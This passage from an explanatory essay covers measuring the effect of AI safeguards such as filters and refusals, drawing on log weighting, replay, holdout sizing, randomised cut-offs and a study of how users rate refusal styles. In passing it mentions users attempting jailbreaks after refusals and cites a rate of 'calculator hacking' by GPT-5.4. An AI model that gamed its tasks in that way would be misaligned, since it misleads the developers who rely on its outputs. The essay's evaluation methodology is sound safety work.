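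An auditor should care more about errors in the estimated values than about regret, and the methods can rank very differently on the two measures. For the summaries, the learned representation was the worst method for choosing a model but had the smallest typical error in a model's average score, at 0.020. The error was 0.048 for both the pooled fit and the log alone, and 0.084 for the experiment alone. A doubly robust correction reduced the log-only error from 0.048 to 0.039 but increased the other three errors, because a small experiment gives a noisy correction.

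Jin and Syrgkanis built each log and experiment by resampling stored outputs, so none of these tests involved real users choosing models. Each run of the summary test also had only about ten test articles. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised experiment.

### Why the theorem covers only one round

The theorem assumes that the output depends only on the prompt and the model. This assumption is plausible for the first response of a model with no memory of the user, but it usually fails by the second. After a refusal, a determined user may try a jailbreak, while a curious user may change the subject, so the second output also depends on the user's hidden intent.

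Adding the second message to the stored prompt doesn't fix this, because the refusal influenced what the user wrote. The simulator would have to reproduce the users' behaviour as well as the model's. If the model uses past conversations, or the safeguard depends on an account's history, the assumption fails even in the first round unless the developer stores those inputs too.

### Checking weighted estimates against experiments

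Researchers in other fields have tested non-randomised methods in cases where a randomised experiment had already measured the effect. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) did this with 663 large advertising experiments on Facebook. Each experiment randomly assigned users, typically 90% to a test group that could see the ad and 10% to a control group that couldn't. Some users in the test group never saw the ad, because it was shown only when it won an automatic auction. The researchers ignored the control group, compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who didn't, and checked the result against the experiment's.

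They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely the person was to respond. They tried propensity score matching and double machine learning, which corrects for confounding with flexible models of both exposure and outcome. The table gives the median lift, where lift is the percentage by which an ad raised an outcome among the people who saw it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
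|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Chance can't explain these errors, since the median experiment had more than 7 million users. Gordon and colleagues attribute them more to the data than to the methods. Facebook used detailed information at the moment of each auction to choose who saw each ad, and didn't keep it for later analysis. People who spend more time online were also more likely both to see an ad and to buy something.

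The best-known comparison of this kind dates from 1986, when the economist Robert LaLonde took a job-training programme that an experiment had already evaluated and replaced its control group with people from national surveys. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the research that followed. In the experiment, training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. With the survey groups as controls, the estimates were often large and negative. The groups were hardly comparable, since men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975 and men in one of the surveys about $19,000, a gap of roughly 1.6 standard deviations.

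In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to keep only the comparable survey members, and came close to the experimental estimate of $1,794 for a subset of the men. Imbens and Xu find that modern methods give similar answers once the groups overlap. But when they apply the same methods to earnings from before the training, which the training can't have changed, they generally still find an effect. Agreement between the methods is therefore not evidence that their estimates are right.

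Both lessons apply to deployment logs. LaLonde's survey groups resemble a comparison between products with different users, such as Fable and Mythos, where the first task is to find comparable prompts. The Facebook study resembles a case where a complicated system switches on the safeguard and nobody saved the system's inputs. An operator can save the risk score, the cut-off and the filter version far more easily than Facebook can save billions of auctions. But if the rule involves no chance, saving all its inputs only shows that there is no overlap.

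The errors may not be the same size for safeguards as for ads. Most ads have small effects, so even modest confounding can be several times larger than the effect. A safeguard that halves harm is easier to detect, though in the invented log the confounding was still larger than the effect.

Replay lets developers inexpensively run a test like LaLonde's on their own logs. They can weight the log to estimate a safeguard's effect on outputs, then replay the same prompts and see how far the weighted estimate is from the replayed one. By repeating this for many sets of weights, they could also learn whether the SMD or the KS statistic better predicts the error on real prompts. If weighting fails this test, developers have little reason to trust it for outcomes that replay can't check, such as whether blocked users come back.

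### How large a randomised share has to be

For those outcomes, an operator can switch the safeguard off for a small random share of traffic, often called a holdout. When the holdout is a small part of the traffic, the number of unguarded prompts it needs is about:

n = 7.85 / (p × r²)

Here p is the rate of harm without the safeguard and r is the fraction of harm that the safeguard prevents. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. If a harm is as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, at 35 per 100,000, and the safeguard prevents half of it, the holdout needs about 90,000 prompts. If the holdout is 1% of traffic, the experiment covers 9 million prompts. An even split would need only about 270,000 prompts, but 135,000 of them would run without the safeguard, rather than 90,000.

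The ethical problem with the experiment is that it allows extra harmful outputs. Their number is n × p × r, or 7.85 / r, which is about 16 in the example. The rate of harm cancels out, so a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many unguarded prompts but still leads to about 16 extra harmful outputs. The number is higher for a weaker safeguard, reaching about 79 if the safeguard prevents only a tenth of the harm.

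These figures assume independent prompts. Because blocked users try again, the operator should randomise whole accounts rather than single prompts. With 50 prompts per account and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the holdout has to be 5.9 times larger, and the extra harmful outputs rise to about 90.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Ninety more rude replies may be acceptable in order to learn whether a filter works, but even one more usable recipe for a biological weapon would not be. For the most serious harms, developers should use replay to study the outputs and leave the safeguard on.

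### Milder ways to randomise

An operator can learn a great deal without switching off a safeguard that people already rely on.

A developer can first give a new safeguard to a small random share of accounts. The experiment in the example would then need about 45,000 guarded prompts. Everyone else has the same protection as before, so the test adds no harm.

If an operator has to introduce a safeguard over several weeks anyway, it can randomise the order in which accounts receive it. Comparing accounts that have the safeguard with those still waiting shows only short-term effects, because the comparison ends when the last accounts receive it.

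An operator can **randomise the cut-off**. If a filter blocks prompts that score above 0.8, the operator could set the cut-off at 0.75 for a random half of accounts and at 0.85 for the rest. Prompts that score between those values then have a 50% chance of being blocked. This lets the operator estimate the filter's effect across that range, whereas regression discontinuity estimates it only at the cut-off. The filter still blocks everything above 0.85, so this design doesn't measure its effect on the most dangerous prompts.

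The filter can block the same prompts for everyone and randomise whether a blocked user sees a short refusal, an explanation or a safer answer.

If the operator does use a holdout, it can make the estimate more precise by borrowing from Facebook's design. In Facebook's control group, the ad still takes part in the auction, and Facebook replaces it with the runner-up only if it wins. Similarly, an operator can run a filter on every prompt and record its decision, but not act on that decision in the holdout. To measure the effect on immediate responses, the analyst can then compare only flagged prompts across the two groups, leaving out the many others on which the filter had no effect.

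### A randomised study of refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, randomised what people saw after a request. They asked 480 people in the United States to play a benign or malicious role. For the request "How do vaccines work?", the role was either a medical student or someone writing a speech against vaccines. Each participant rated eight chatbot replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. Four were full answers, and the others were a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, and "partial compliance", a vague answer that doesn't mention refusing. Each style appeared equally often with each kind of topic.

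The table shows how much lower people rated each style than a full answer for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Style | Everyone | Benign role | Malicious role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.7 | −4.1 | −3.3 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.1 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Redirection | −2.8 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Partial compliance | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.3 |

Partial compliance was clearly the least unpopular style and direct refusal the most unpopular, for both satisfaction and helpfulness. For helpfulness, the figures do not support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that people in malicious roles react more negatively to refusals than people in benign roles. Their regression has separate terms for the role, the style of reply and whether the reply suited the role. These terms have no meaning individually, because the role and the style together determine whether the reply was suitable. The last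 two columns of the table add the terms up, and show that every style of refusal lowered helpfulness more in the benign role.

Randomisation makes the comparison between styles fair, but the setting was unrealistic. The participants had no real need for an answer and, unlike the users in *RAW*, couldn't rephrase a request or leave. The experiment also provides no evidence about harm prevented, because the researchers had screened every reply, including the full answers, to make sure it was harmless.

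Such ratings could serve as the scores in Jin and Syrgkanis's formula. Suppose replay shows that a new policy would turn direct refusals into partial compliance for 20% of borderline prompts. The average helpfulness rating across all the borderline prompts would rise by 0.2 × (3.7 − 1.4), or about 0.5 points, if real users rate replies as the role-players did. A developer would still have to use replay to check whether the vaguer answers give away anything dangerous.
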